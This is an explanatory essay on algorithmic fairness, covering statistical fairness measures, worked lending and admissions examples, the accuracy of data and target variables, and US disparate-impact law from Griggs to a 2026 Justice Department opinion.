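Green cites evidence for such reforms. Some American programmes that support high-risk defendants have improved their well-being and reduced reoffending. Several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not increase. One study found that detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes people more likely to offend later, with no net effect.

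"Escape" overstates what the reform achieves. The theorem still applies because the groups' base rates still differ and the predictions are still imperfect. If a needless high score does harm *h*, the average harm to people who have no new arrest differs between the groups by (0.448 − 0.235) × *h*, or about 0.21*h*. Replacing jail with help makes *h* much smaller but leaves the 0.21 unchanged.

Reforms before the decision could remove the conflict. In the lending example, if better jobs moved 200 people in group B from the low score to the high one, and 80% of high scorers still repaid, group B would have 400 high scorers and a base rate of 60%, the same as group A. The bank would then pass every group measure with a single cut-off. But that reform might take a generation, and equal base rates don't guarantee equal error rates, as Hedden's example of two rooms of coins shows.

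### What an institution owes anyone

Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook that includes *Classification*, now thinks that comparing groups has distracted researchers from other questions. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. A court would still jail people for crimes it expected them to commit, and they might still be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Comparing groups doesn't answer the old question of whether a state may do this to anyone.

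*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes a judge who refuses parole to every prisoner, regardless of the facts of the case. The judge satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds, but every prisoner who deserved parole has grounds for complaint.

Narayanan also discusses a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even a short stay in jail does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If they are right, courts shouldn't detain anyone because of a risk score, and equalizing the errors in detention is irrelevant. But their conclusion depends on hypothetical choices and on counting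 a defendant's freedom as important as a victim's safety. Narayanan acknowledges that other methods might give different answers.

Hiring software raises a similar problem. Some employers ask applicants to answer set questions on video, and a program scores the answers. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to one candidate's video, the tool Retorio gave the same performance a much higher score. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent experts check whether its product predicts job performance. A program that scored people at random would accept every group at the same rate, so a test of statistical parity would not reveal that its scores were random.

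Narayanan argues that a useless hiring program harms applicants even if it has no group bias, because making them perform for a machine demeans them. Employers mostly use these tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. Anderson's theory explains this wrong better than any group fairness measure, because the complaint is about whom employers feel free to treat this way.

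Still, comparing groups has helped people notice these systems. Narayanan grants that disparities are easy to measure and quickly cause public concern. Far fewer people might have asked whether COMPAS should influence detention if reporters had not published the racial gap.

### Closing the gap with a just world

Fazelpour and Lipton think it is a mistake to use the measures even as a guide to how far society is from justice. The reasoning behind such a guide is that in a just society the bank would perhaps lend to equal shares of groups A and B, so narrowing the present gap would be progress. They explain their objection with a distinction from political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just society and judge the real one by its distance from that ideal. Non-ideal theorists start with an actual complaint, investigate its causes, and ask who can and should do something about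 them.

The lending example shows how the ideal approach can go wrong by copying one feature of a just society without the conditions that make it beneficial. If the bank divided its 600 loans equally, its approval rates would match those it might have in a just world. But group B would still have lower incomes, and most of its new borrowers would default.

Fazelpour and Lipton give a real case from admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. Researchers trained a model that had to accept men and women at equal rates but could not use their sex. It relied instead on clues such as the applicant's chosen subfield. Suppose there are 80 places, and men and women in the same subfield have the same chance of getting one:

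| Applicants | Women admitted, before / after | Men admitted, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Human–computer interaction: 60 women, 20 men | 15 / 24 | 5 / 8 |
| Machine learning: 40 women, 80 men | 20 / 16 | 40 / 32 |
| Total | 35 / 40 | 45 / 40 |

In these invented figures, the programme reaches perfect parity by raising the admission rate in human–computer interaction from 25% to 40% and cutting it in machine learning from 50% to 40%. More women get in overall, but fewer enter machine learning, where women are scarce. Future applicants would also have a reason to avoid that subfield.

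A gap in rates doesn't show what caused it, either. American universities admit white students at different rates from both Asian and black students, and statistical parity treats the two differences alike. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that Asian students do well despite a history of discrimination, whereas discrimination helps explain why black students have fewer places. A university that corrected both gaps in the same way would ignore the most important difference between them.

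Theories of structural injustice also offer a different interpretation of the impossibility theorem. A bank controls only its own decisions, while many other people and institutions have shaped its applicants' incomes and records. On this reading, the theorem shows that the bank can't remove every disparity by itself, which is less surprising than the claim that fairness is impossible.

Reformers still need ideals. They couldn't say that having fewer women enter machine learning was worse unless they had some idea of what would be better. Fazelpour and Lipton, following Anderson's later work, treat ideals as hypotheses about what might solve a problem, which people should revise if they don't help. If the bank found that creditworthy people in group B scored badly because it ignored their rent payments, it could add those records, but if the cause was insecure work, changing its cut-offs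 wouldn't remove that cause.

### Cases that cannot wait

The most practical objection to all these critics is that institutions have to decide cases now. A judge can't postpone a bail hearing until the city has better schools, and the bank must give its 600 loans to somebody. Green's method produces a list of reforms but no rule for dividing the loans in the meantime. Reforms also create new decisions of the same kind. In ProPublica's data, 3,028 black and white defendants had medium or high scores. If Broward County had only 1,000 places on a support programme, it would need a rule for choosing among them, and that rule would again make more mistakes about some groups than others.

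Relational equality offers the bank some guidance. The bank could give priority to applicants who need a loan to stay housed or get to work. But asking applicants about their need could humiliate them, a danger that both Wolff and Anderson see in luck egalitarianism.

Narayanan proposes redesigning the whole decision system, including its staff, appeals and budget, as a middle way between adjusting a model and waiting for society to change. For example, Juan Carlos Perdomo found that a welfare programme can sometimes do more good by helping more people than by predicting better who needs help. Suppose an agency has $100,000 for grants of $1,000. With a simple rule that sends 70% of grants to people in real need, it would reach 70 of them. If it spent $20,000 on a better model, it could afford only 80 grants, and more than 87.5% of those would have to go to people in real need for the agency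 to reach more of them.

### Reforms beyond the builder's power

A programmer at the bank can't build flats or raise wages. If justice requires such changes, it may seem to require either nothing of her in particular or far too much. Young considers the objection that her view makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything, and answers it by separating responsibility from blame. People who take part in an unjust structure, including Sandy, share a responsibility to work with others to change it, even if they did nothing wrong. How much they should do depends on their position. Kasirzadeh applies four of Young's considerations to algorithms: a person's power, privileges, interest in change, and membership in a group that can act together. The bank's directors therefore have to do more than the programmer, who might still warn them about the effects of the model or join colleagues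 in objecting to it.

Young's way of dividing responsibility is reasonable but vague. She deliberately leaves people free to judge how to meet theirs, so it is hard to tell when a company has done enough. In 2016, reporters found that white residents of American cities were more than twice as likely as black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the result perpetuates racial inequality, but doubts that scholars can settle how much of the country's past injustice one retailer should have to repair.

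Some critics also fear that modest improvements make bad institutions look acceptable and so delay reform. Narayanan says this is hard to test. Without better evidence, this fear is a weak reason for the bank to leave an avoidable error in place, because the delay would harm the applicants the bank wrongly refuses.

### Which inequalities matter

Substantive fairness also depends on a view of which inequalities are unjust. Step 1 of Green's method is to ask whether a difference reflects a social hierarchy, and people who disagree about justice will answer differently. Green admits this, and says the method is closest to relational equality but cannot settle the disputes among egalitarians. So a bank that adopts the method still has to choose between theories of justice.

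Anderson's partial test is that an inequality matters if it lets some people dominate others or leaves them unable to take part in society as equals. Homelessness meets this test and being unable to afford expensive holidays does not, but many cases fall in between. Sandy needs a car loan, for example, while for someone in a city with good trains it would only be a convenience. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) criticizes relational egalitarians for having no theory of fairness as rigorous or detailed as their rivals'. Pomona College's course notes for *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* point out that if society owes people health care so that they can live as equals, it is unclear what it owes someone with a terminal illness who can't do so even with care. The notes suggest that Anderson should appeal to humanitarian reasons as well, which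 would mean that equal standing is only part of what people owe each other.

The answer to step 1 also depends on facts. Green believes the racial difference in reoffending is partly real, not just a product of how police make arrests. If it were mostly a product of policing, a reformer would have less reason to start with the causes of crime and more to start with the police and their records.

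## Whether the data describe people truly

Police can only arrest people for crimes they know about, so arrest records are an indirect measure of crime. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) cites evidence that police arrest black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime. If so, some of the racial gap in the COMPAS data is due to policing rather than differences in behaviour. Two people could agree about justice and still choose different fairness measures because only one of them trusts the arrest records.

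### What we want to know, what we record and what we decide

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes a decision using three "spaces", each a collection of people or results with a way of measuring how far apart any two of them are.

- **The construct space** contains the qualities the decision-maker would like to know about, such as an applicant's perseverance.
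- **The observed space** contains what the decision-maker can record, such as the applicant's answers to a questionnaire about perseverance.
- **The decision space** contains the possible results, such as a college place or a rejection.

Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so a designer has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues discuss two assumptions:

- **"What you see is what you get":** the records are accurate. For any two people, the recorded difference between them is almost exactly the true difference.
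- **"We're all equal":** the true qualities are spread in almost the same way in every group. If the records show a large gap between groups, the way people were measured must have produced it.

Both assumptions can be false, since two groups might really differ while the records exaggerate the difference. There is sometimes evidence against the first assumption. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African-American students and may not measure their ability properly.

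The second assumption can also express a moral view. Someone might accept that the groups differ in ability today but think a college should treat them as equal because the difference comes from bad schools. Friedler and colleagues use one assumption for both views because the mathematics is the same, but the practical consequences differ. A bank that wrongly believes two groups are equally able to repay will be surprised by the defaults, while one that treats them as equal on moral grounds expects the defaults and has to decide who will pay for them.

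### From an assumption to a measure

Yeom and Tschantz work out which of the standard measures each assumption supports. Let Y′ be the truth, Y the record and D the decision. They say that a model amplifies a disparity if the gap in decisions is larger than the true gap:

|P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D = 1 | G = B)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | G = A) − P(Y′ = 1 | G = B)|

In their view, an assumption supports a measure if it implies that every model satisfying the measure avoids amplifying the disparity, and that a perfectly accurate model satisfies the measure.

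**Statistical parity** fits the assumption that the groups are equal. If equal shares of both groups would repay, a perfect model also lends to equal shares. Statistical parity makes the gap in decisions zero, so that gap can never be larger than the true one. But if the true base rates are 60% and 40%, as in the lending example, a theorem by Yeom and Tschantz implies that a model satisfying statistical parity can be right about at most 90% of people, averaged over the two groups.

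**Equalized odds** fits the assumption that the records are accurate. Suppose a bank lends to a share *t* of the people who would repay and a share *f* of those who would not, and that *t* and *f* are the same in both groups. In a group with base rate *p*, the approval rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives:

gap in approval rates = (*t* − *f*) × (gap in base rates)

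Since *t* and *f* are between 0 and 1, the gap in approval rates cannot be larger than the gap in recorded base rates. If the records are accurate, the recorded gap is also the true gap. A perfect model has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0 in both groups, so it passes.

The argument fails if the records are wrong. When the example bank equalizes true positive rates using its records, it lends to 54.5% of group A and 45.5% of group B. If the groups were in fact equally likely to repay, the bank would have created a nine-point gap in lending rates.

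**Predictive parity** sets no useful limit under either assumption. A bank could satisfy it while lending to 540 people in A and 60 in B, which is 90% of one group and 10% of the other. In each group, 62.5% of borrowers would repay, and 37.5% of the people the bank refused would have been able to repay.

By this standard, the original bank amplifies a disparity even if its records are perfect, because its approval rates differ by 33 points and the base rates by only 20. A defender of the single cut-off could reply that this is bound to happen when a bank turns probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. If everyone in A had a 51% chance of repaying and everyone in B had a 49% chance, a cut-off of 50% would give loans to all of A and none of B. So justifying the measure takes not only facts but also the moral premise that gaps in decisions should not exceed real gaps. Yeom and Tschantz treat amplification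 as a reason to investigate a model and deliberately offer no algorithm for removing it.

### Sixty borrowers on unfair terms

Suppose the example bank got its figures by lending once to all 1,200 applicants, but charged group B higher interest than group A. In group B, 360 people defaulted. Sixty of them, all with low scores, would have repaid at group A's rate. The bank recorded these 60 as bad risks, although they could have repaid a loan on fair terms.

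| Group B, if the bank lends only to high scorers | According to the records | On fair terms |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 240 of 600 (40%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Creditworthy people refused (false negative rate) | 80 of 240 (33.3%) | 140 of 300 (46.7%) |
| Others given loans (false positive rate) | 40 of 360 (11.1%) | 40 of 300 (13.3%) |
| Borrowers who repay | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
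| Refused people who would have repaid | 80 of 400 (20%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |

The bank refuses 11.1% of creditworthy applicants in group A. According to the records, the refusal rate for creditworthy applicants in group B is three times as high, but it is actually more than four times as high. The scores also turn out not to be calibrated, because 35% of low scorers in B would repay, compared with 20% in A. People who reject equalized odds and care only about calibration therefore have a complaint too.

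It also matters which people the bank misjudged. If 40 of the 60 had been high scorers, the false negative rate in B would still have been 33.3%.

Applying a fairness measure to the faulty records does not solve the problem. If the bank used those records to equalize true positive rates, they would show it lending to 72.7% of creditworthy people in both groups, but the true figure for B would be about 62%.

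Correcting the records might not help the 60 either. The bank would raise the score of B's low scorers from 0.20 to 0.35, but that is still too low for a loan if the cut-off is 0.5. The bank would need new information to tell the 140 who would repay from the 260 who would not.

The true gap between the groups is now 10 points, half the recorded gap of 20. For such cases, Yeom and Tschantz propose a test in which α is the fraction of the recorded gap that is real:

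gap in approval rates ≤ α × (recorded gap in base rates)

If α is 0, the test is statistical parity. Here α is 0.5, so approval rates may differ by at most 10 points, and group A can receive at most 330 of the 600 loans, leaving 270 for B. The bank loses accuracy if it sets α too low and may amplify the disparity if it sets α too high. The test suits the common situation in which records are partly wrong, but it limits only the size of the gap in approval rates, so a bank could pass it and still lend to the wrong people in both groups.

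### Individual against group fairness

One dispute that looks like a conflict of principles also rests on assumptions about the data. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) imagines an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A man who is not invited to an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications were invited. The employer has made the groups more equal, but seems to have broken the rule that similar people should receive similar decisions.

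Dwork and colleagues, who proposed that rule, calculated how far it can diverge from statistical parity. The largest gap in approval rates it allows is the "earthmover distance" between the groups. This is the least movement needed to make one group's scores match the other's, counting both how many people move and how far. In the lending example, two thirds of A and one third of B have high scores. To make B match A, a third of B's members would have to move from 0.2 to 0.8, a distance of 0.6. The earthmover distance is 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2, so approval rates may differ by up to 20 percentage points. To close the gap completely, the bank would have to give everyone the same chance or treat people with the same score differently.

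This calculation uses the scores as the measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues say that the measure would ideally capture how alike people truly are for the task, but that in practice it will be society's best approximation. They point out that lenders already use such a measure, the credit score.

A measure of how similar two people are is hard to create from scratch. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two job applicants with a year's experience each, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. If a third applicant has a bachelor's degree and four years' experience, it is unclear which of the other two she resembles more, or by how much. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to compare a small sample of pairs. This is more practical than comparing everyone, but it cannot guarantee that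 the system treats every similar pair similarly.

The panel would also need to decide whether the records describe people accurately. Dwork and colleagues describe one argument for affirmative action, which is that existing measures miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. On this argument, the strongest applicants in a disadvantaged group should count as similar to the strongest in the other group, even if their test scores are lower. If the panel matched everyone by rank within their group, much as Roemer does, the distance between the groups would disappear, and treating similar people similarly would produce statistical parity.

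Binns concludes that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle. Each has a version for either view of why groups differ:

| Why the groups differ | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare the records as they are | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Adjust the records for group disadvantage | Statistical parity |

Suppose a college decides that discrimination lowers the SAT scores of one group by 100 points. It could then treat an applicant from that group with 1,500 points as similar to someone from the other group with 1,600. A rejected applicant from the other group with 1,550 might say she was better qualified, but she would really be disputing the college's 100-point assumption. She might also ask the college to judge her as an individual. Binns argues that no model can do this, because even an individually fair one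 predicts her outcome from what happened to earlier people with the same features.

Binns is right that choosing between individual and group measures does not settle much. But the two rows of the table combine two separate questions, whether the records are accurate and who is responsible for what they show. In Binns's lending example, women have worse repayment records than men because clerks gave men more time to pay and because women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. The clerks' leniency toward men made the records misleading, while the expenses are real and could cause a default however fairly the clerks behave. Both the leniency and the unequal burden of expenses may be unjust, but better record-keeping would correct only the distortion caused by the leniency.

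Binns also links equal false positive rates to the belief that unjust structures explain the gap, whereas Yeom and Tschantz link equalized odds to accurate records. Yeom and Tschantz have the stronger case, because the records determine which predictions count as errors. Someone who thinks the police arrest black people too readily should therefore distrust both ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's evidence of predictive parity, since both rely on arrest records.

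### Predicting cost instead of illness

Records can be accurate and still describe the wrong thing. In the best-known case, American hospitals used a commercial algorithm that predicted patients' costs to find those who needed extra care, and offered them dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied this algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). It was typical of tools then applied to about 200 million people a year in the United States.

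The study used records from one large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

The algorithm did not use race. But at the 97th percentile of its scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

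The difference arose from the target variable, which was the cost of each patient's care the following year. The algorithm predicted this cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and white patients' care $4,995. However, black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for some black patients to get care, and that others trusted doctors less or received worse treatment from them. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how ill black patients were.

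The same scores were calibrated for cost but not for health. Every measure that uses the outcome Y depends on what someone chose as Y, so a company can pass a fairness test by choosing a convenient Y.

To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection without building a new algorithm. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

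The researchers also trained new models to predict total costs, avoidable costs or the number of chronic illnesses that flared up. The illness model was somewhat worse than the total cost model at identifying high-cost patients. Patients in the cost model's top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those in the illness model's top 3%.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted costs with predicted illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. That figure does not measure how many hospitals adopted the revised algorithm or whether more black patients received help.

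People with very different theories of justice could support this change, because hospitals using the old target selected healthier patients ahead of sicker ones. But choosing a target also required a judgment about the program's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that cost was a reasonable target if the main purpose was to save money. Hospitals also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. If some very ill patients gained little from extra nursing, a hospital would have to choose between need and benefit, as the British health service did with livers.

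### Evidence about the records

An audit can help settle whether records are accurate by comparing them with an independent source. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had laboratory results as well as insurance claims, but most outside researchers never see a company's predictions and data together. Designers can also improve the measurement, for example by removing test questions that work differently for different groups.

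Experiments can show what caused a gap. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned black patients to black or white doctors. Patients with black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care, so at least part of the difference in care came from how patients and doctors interacted.

The bank could run a similar experiment. It could offer its old interest rate to 300 randomly chosen applicants from B and offer the other 300 the rate it charges A. If the 60 borrowers in the example are typical, about 120 people in the first group would repay and about 150 in the second. A difference that large would seldom arise by chance. The bank would learn how much its terms had lowered B's repayment rate, but not which of the people who defaulted at the old rate would have repaid on fair terms.

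An audit can only check a record against other records, which may also be wrong. For example, a count of chronic illnesses includes only those that have been diagnosed, and people who rarely see a doctor may have others. The count might therefore still underestimate how ill black patients are. A questionnaire may be the best available measure of qualities such as perseverance. Designers who cannot find out how much of a gap is real could at least state their estimate and test whether a different one would change their decisions.

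### Who pays for a real difference

According to the bank's corrected records, 60% of group A and 50% of group B would repay. The remaining gap amounts to 60 people in group B. Suppose these people would have been able to repay with access to the same schools and jobs as group A. The bank now has accurate information about them, but even if everyone agreed on how the gap arose, people could still disagree about who should bear the cost.

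*Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter in the same textbook as *Classification*, sets out three answers:

| View | What it requires | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Treat people alike if they are equally qualified now | Nobody, since better information also helps the decision-maker |
| Middle | Discount differences that past injustice caused | The decision-maker, who may pass on the cost |
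| Broad | Give people of equal ability and ambition equal chances throughout life | Taxpayers |

The narrow view adds no cost for the bank, but it leaves the 60 people at a disadvantage because of the schools they went to.

The middle view resembles a Texas law that guarantees a place at a state university to everyone who finishes in the top 10% of their high school class. Under that law, a student from a poor school competes mainly with classmates who had similar opportunities. One argument for this view is that a decision-maker should not compound an earlier injustice. If the state gave a student a bad education, a university that rejects her because of her test scores worsens the effects of that wrong, even if the scores accurately predict her grades.

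This argument is stronger for universities than for banks. A university can offer summer courses to help new students catch up, and an employer can train people on the job, though another company may hire them before the employer recovers the cost. *Relative notions of fairness* itself describes a large bank loan to someone who cannot repay it as taking the middle view too far. In this case the broad view seems better, because taxpayers can fund schools, training or grants that do not leave the recipients in debt.

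The bank has a different responsibility towards the 60 people it charged unfair interest. It caused their defaults, so it owes them corrected records and perhaps compensation, whatever it owes anyone else. But if it has only 600 loans to give, helping group B may mean giving fewer loans to applicants in A, who set neither the interest rates nor the school budgets.

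## Equal treatment against equal effect in discrimination law

If a bank refuses a loan to an applicant from group A so that it can lend more to group B, she might sue for what American lawyers call disparate treatment, claiming that the bank treated her differently because of her group. If the bank uses a single cut-off for everyone, a creditworthy applicant from B whom it refuses might sue for disparate impact, claiming that a neutral rule shut out far more of her group than of A without sufficient justification. A bank that protects itself against one of these lawsuits may therefore expose itself to the other.

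### Two theories behind the law

According to the anticlassification theory, discrimination is wrong because it sorts people by race or sex. Under this theory, it does not matter which group gains, and a rule that never mentions race is acceptable even if its effects are unequal. The theory is the legal counterpart of the ideal of blindness in formal equality of opportunity.

According to antisubordination theory, discrimination is wrong because it keeps a group at the bottom of society. The American legal scholar Owen Fiss gave an early version in 1976, arguing that the state should not worsen or perpetuate the position of an especially disadvantaged group. Neutral rules can have this effect, and a rule that takes account of race can sometimes reverse it. The theory has much in common with Anderson's idea that people should stand as equals.

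Racially segregated schools were wrong under both theories because they sorted children by race and kept black Americans in a subordinate position. The theories conflict over neutral tests that mostly exclude black applicants, and over employers considering race to hire more of them.

### A diploma rule and a police test

Before 1965, the Duke Power Company in North Carolina employed black workers only in its lowest-paid department. When Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, took effect, the company opened its better jobs to everyone but required a high school diploma or passing scores on standard tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs well without diplomas.

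In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the justices held that job requirements were still unlawful if they acted as "built-in headwinds" for a group and had no proven connection with the work. The ruling created disparate-impact liability.

Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Court refused to apply the same rule under the Constitution. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. The justices held that an unequal effect does not violate the guarantee of equal protection unless there is a discriminatory purpose behind it. They feared that courts might otherwise have to strike down many taxes, welfare rules and licensing laws that burden poorer groups more.

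Since then, courts have mostly applied the anticlassification theory to the Constitution, while Title VII has included elements of both theories. Unequal false positive rates would not by themselves make it unconstitutional for a county to use COMPAS, the risk score used in Broward County. But if the county set a different cut-off for each race to equalize those rates, it would be classifying defendants by race, and judges would demand an exceptionally strong justification.

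### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. A result below four fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of an adverse impact. The guidelines cover jobs and not loans, but the arithmetic for the bank is the same:

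(200 / 600) / (400 / 600) = 0.333 / 0.667 = 0.5

The bank falls well short, and even perfect foresight would raise its ratio only to 0.67 (40% / 60%). The rule therefore only identifies practices that an employer may have to defend, and can't test whether decisions are accurate or even justified.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.99, but people in the second group are twice as likely to be refused. The guidelines soften the rule by letting agencies consider statistical significance and small samples.

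A lender may not know its own ratio, because American rules generally prevent lenders from asking applicants about race except for mortgages. Investigators have instead estimated each person's race from surname and address. In August 2026, the FTC objected in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that this method has high error rates for minorities, and it listed the four-fifths rule among other "suspect" methods. But such errors can also make a gap look smaller. If investigators assigned a random fifth of each group to the wrong one, the bank would appear to lend to 60% of A and 40% of B, and its ratio would appear to be 0.67 instead of 0.5.

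### What it takes to reach 0.8

With 600 loans to make, the bank could reach the four-fifths mark by giving about 333 to A and 267 to B. It could do this by using separate rules for the two groups, or by holding a lottery that ignores group membership and gives every high scorer twice the chance of a low scorer.

| | One cut-off | Separate rules for A and B | One lottery for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
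| Loans to A / B | 400 / 200 | 333 / 267 | 333 / 267 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| High scorer's chance, A / B | 100% / 100% | 83% / 100% | 67% / 67% |
| Low scorer's chance, A / B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 17% | 33% / 33% |
| Loans repaid | 480 | 440 | 360 |

Separate rules cost the bank far less than the lottery, but they are the clearest case of disparate treatment. About 67 high scorers in A would lose loans that they would have received as members of B. In 1991, Congress banned employers from using different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has no clause about cut-offs, but it forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race and sex, and a lower cut-off for one race is hard to describe as anything other than discrimination.

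Equalizing true positive rates would bring the ratio to 0.83, enough to pass the four-fifths rule, but it also requires separate rules for each group. Hellman suggests that a model might use race to interpret other information, such as unstable housing. This is easier to defend because it keeps one cut-off and aims at accuracy, but it still makes someone's score depend partly on her race.

The lottery avoids this objection on its face. The outcome of a lawsuit would depend on whether judges look only at what the rule does or also at why the bank adopted it.

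### The firefighters' exam and Harvard

In 2003, firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion. On the exam for captain, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of black candidates, a ratio of 0.59. No black candidate scored high enough for the vacancies. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. A group of mostly white firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment.

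The firefighters won by five votes to four in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The majority held that an employer may not discard test results because of race unless it has a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The racial disparity in pass rates was not enough, because the exams were related to the job and the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative that would have excluded fewer minority candidates.

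The majority also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A bank that compares several models before using any of them resembles that employer, but one that scores its applicants, dislikes the racial totals and then changes the decisions is in New Haven's position.

Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but thought the ruling had only delayed a bigger conflict. He argued that if the government may not discriminate by race, it also may not pass a law that pushes employers to do so.

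The Court moved further toward the anticlassification theory in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), when it struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote: "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent: "Ignoring race will not equalize a society that is racially unequal." The majority still allowed a university to consider an applicant's account of how race had affected her life, provided it judged what the experience showed about her as an individual. A fixed adjustment for everyone in group B would not meet that condition. The decision also made it harder to defend using race to avoid a disparate impact, although the case did not concern disparate impact.

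### The Justice Department's new reading of Title VII

Under the 1991 amendments to Title VII, a disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less impact.

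In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), that aimed to remove disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order describes this liability as a nearly insurmountable presumption of guilt wherever groups have different outcomes. On paper, though, the three steps allow an employer with a good reason for its test to win. The order's more serious argument is that businesses will balance their workforces by race to avoid the risk of a trial.

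The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) develops this argument. The Office, which advises the executive branch on law within the Justice Department, issued the opinion on June 9 at the request of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The Office argues that almost every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so nearly every employer is at risk of liability. It says an employer's safest protection is to equalize outcomes across groups, which means making decisions because of race. It concludes that since the government may not discriminate by race directly, it may not pressure employers into doing so.

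They do not conclude that Congress's provisions are void. They interpret them as a means of uncovering hidden intentional discrimination, and add three limits:

- **Business necessity.** A practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks count as job-related unless shown otherwise.
- **Cause.** The worker must prove that the practice itself caused the gap, and not outside conditions or some other practice.
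- **Alternatives.** The worker must prove that another practice would have less impact and work equally well, taking cost into account.

Suppose an employer tests 1,200 applicants and gets the same figures as the bank, so that 80% of those who pass would do the job well, compared with 20% of those who fail. The employer has a strong defence on both the old and new readings, because the test predicts performance. The readings differ if nobody has compared the test with performance. Under the 1978 guidelines, the employer would generally need a validation study, whose documentation alone can involve up to 34 "essential" items. On the Office's reading, the test is presumed relevant and a worker would have to show that it is arbitrary. The readings also differ if a fairer test costs $10 more per applicant, because on the Office's reading the extra $12,000 would be enough to defeat the worker's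 claim.

The lending table gives some support to the Office's worry about incentives, since the cheapest way to raise the ratio is to use separate rules for each group. But an employer with a sound test doesn't have to raise its ratio, so the pressure the law creates depends mostly on step 2. A sensible employer will collect honest evidence that its test works if judges accept such evidence, but a quota may look safer if the evidence is too expensive or uncertain to rely on.

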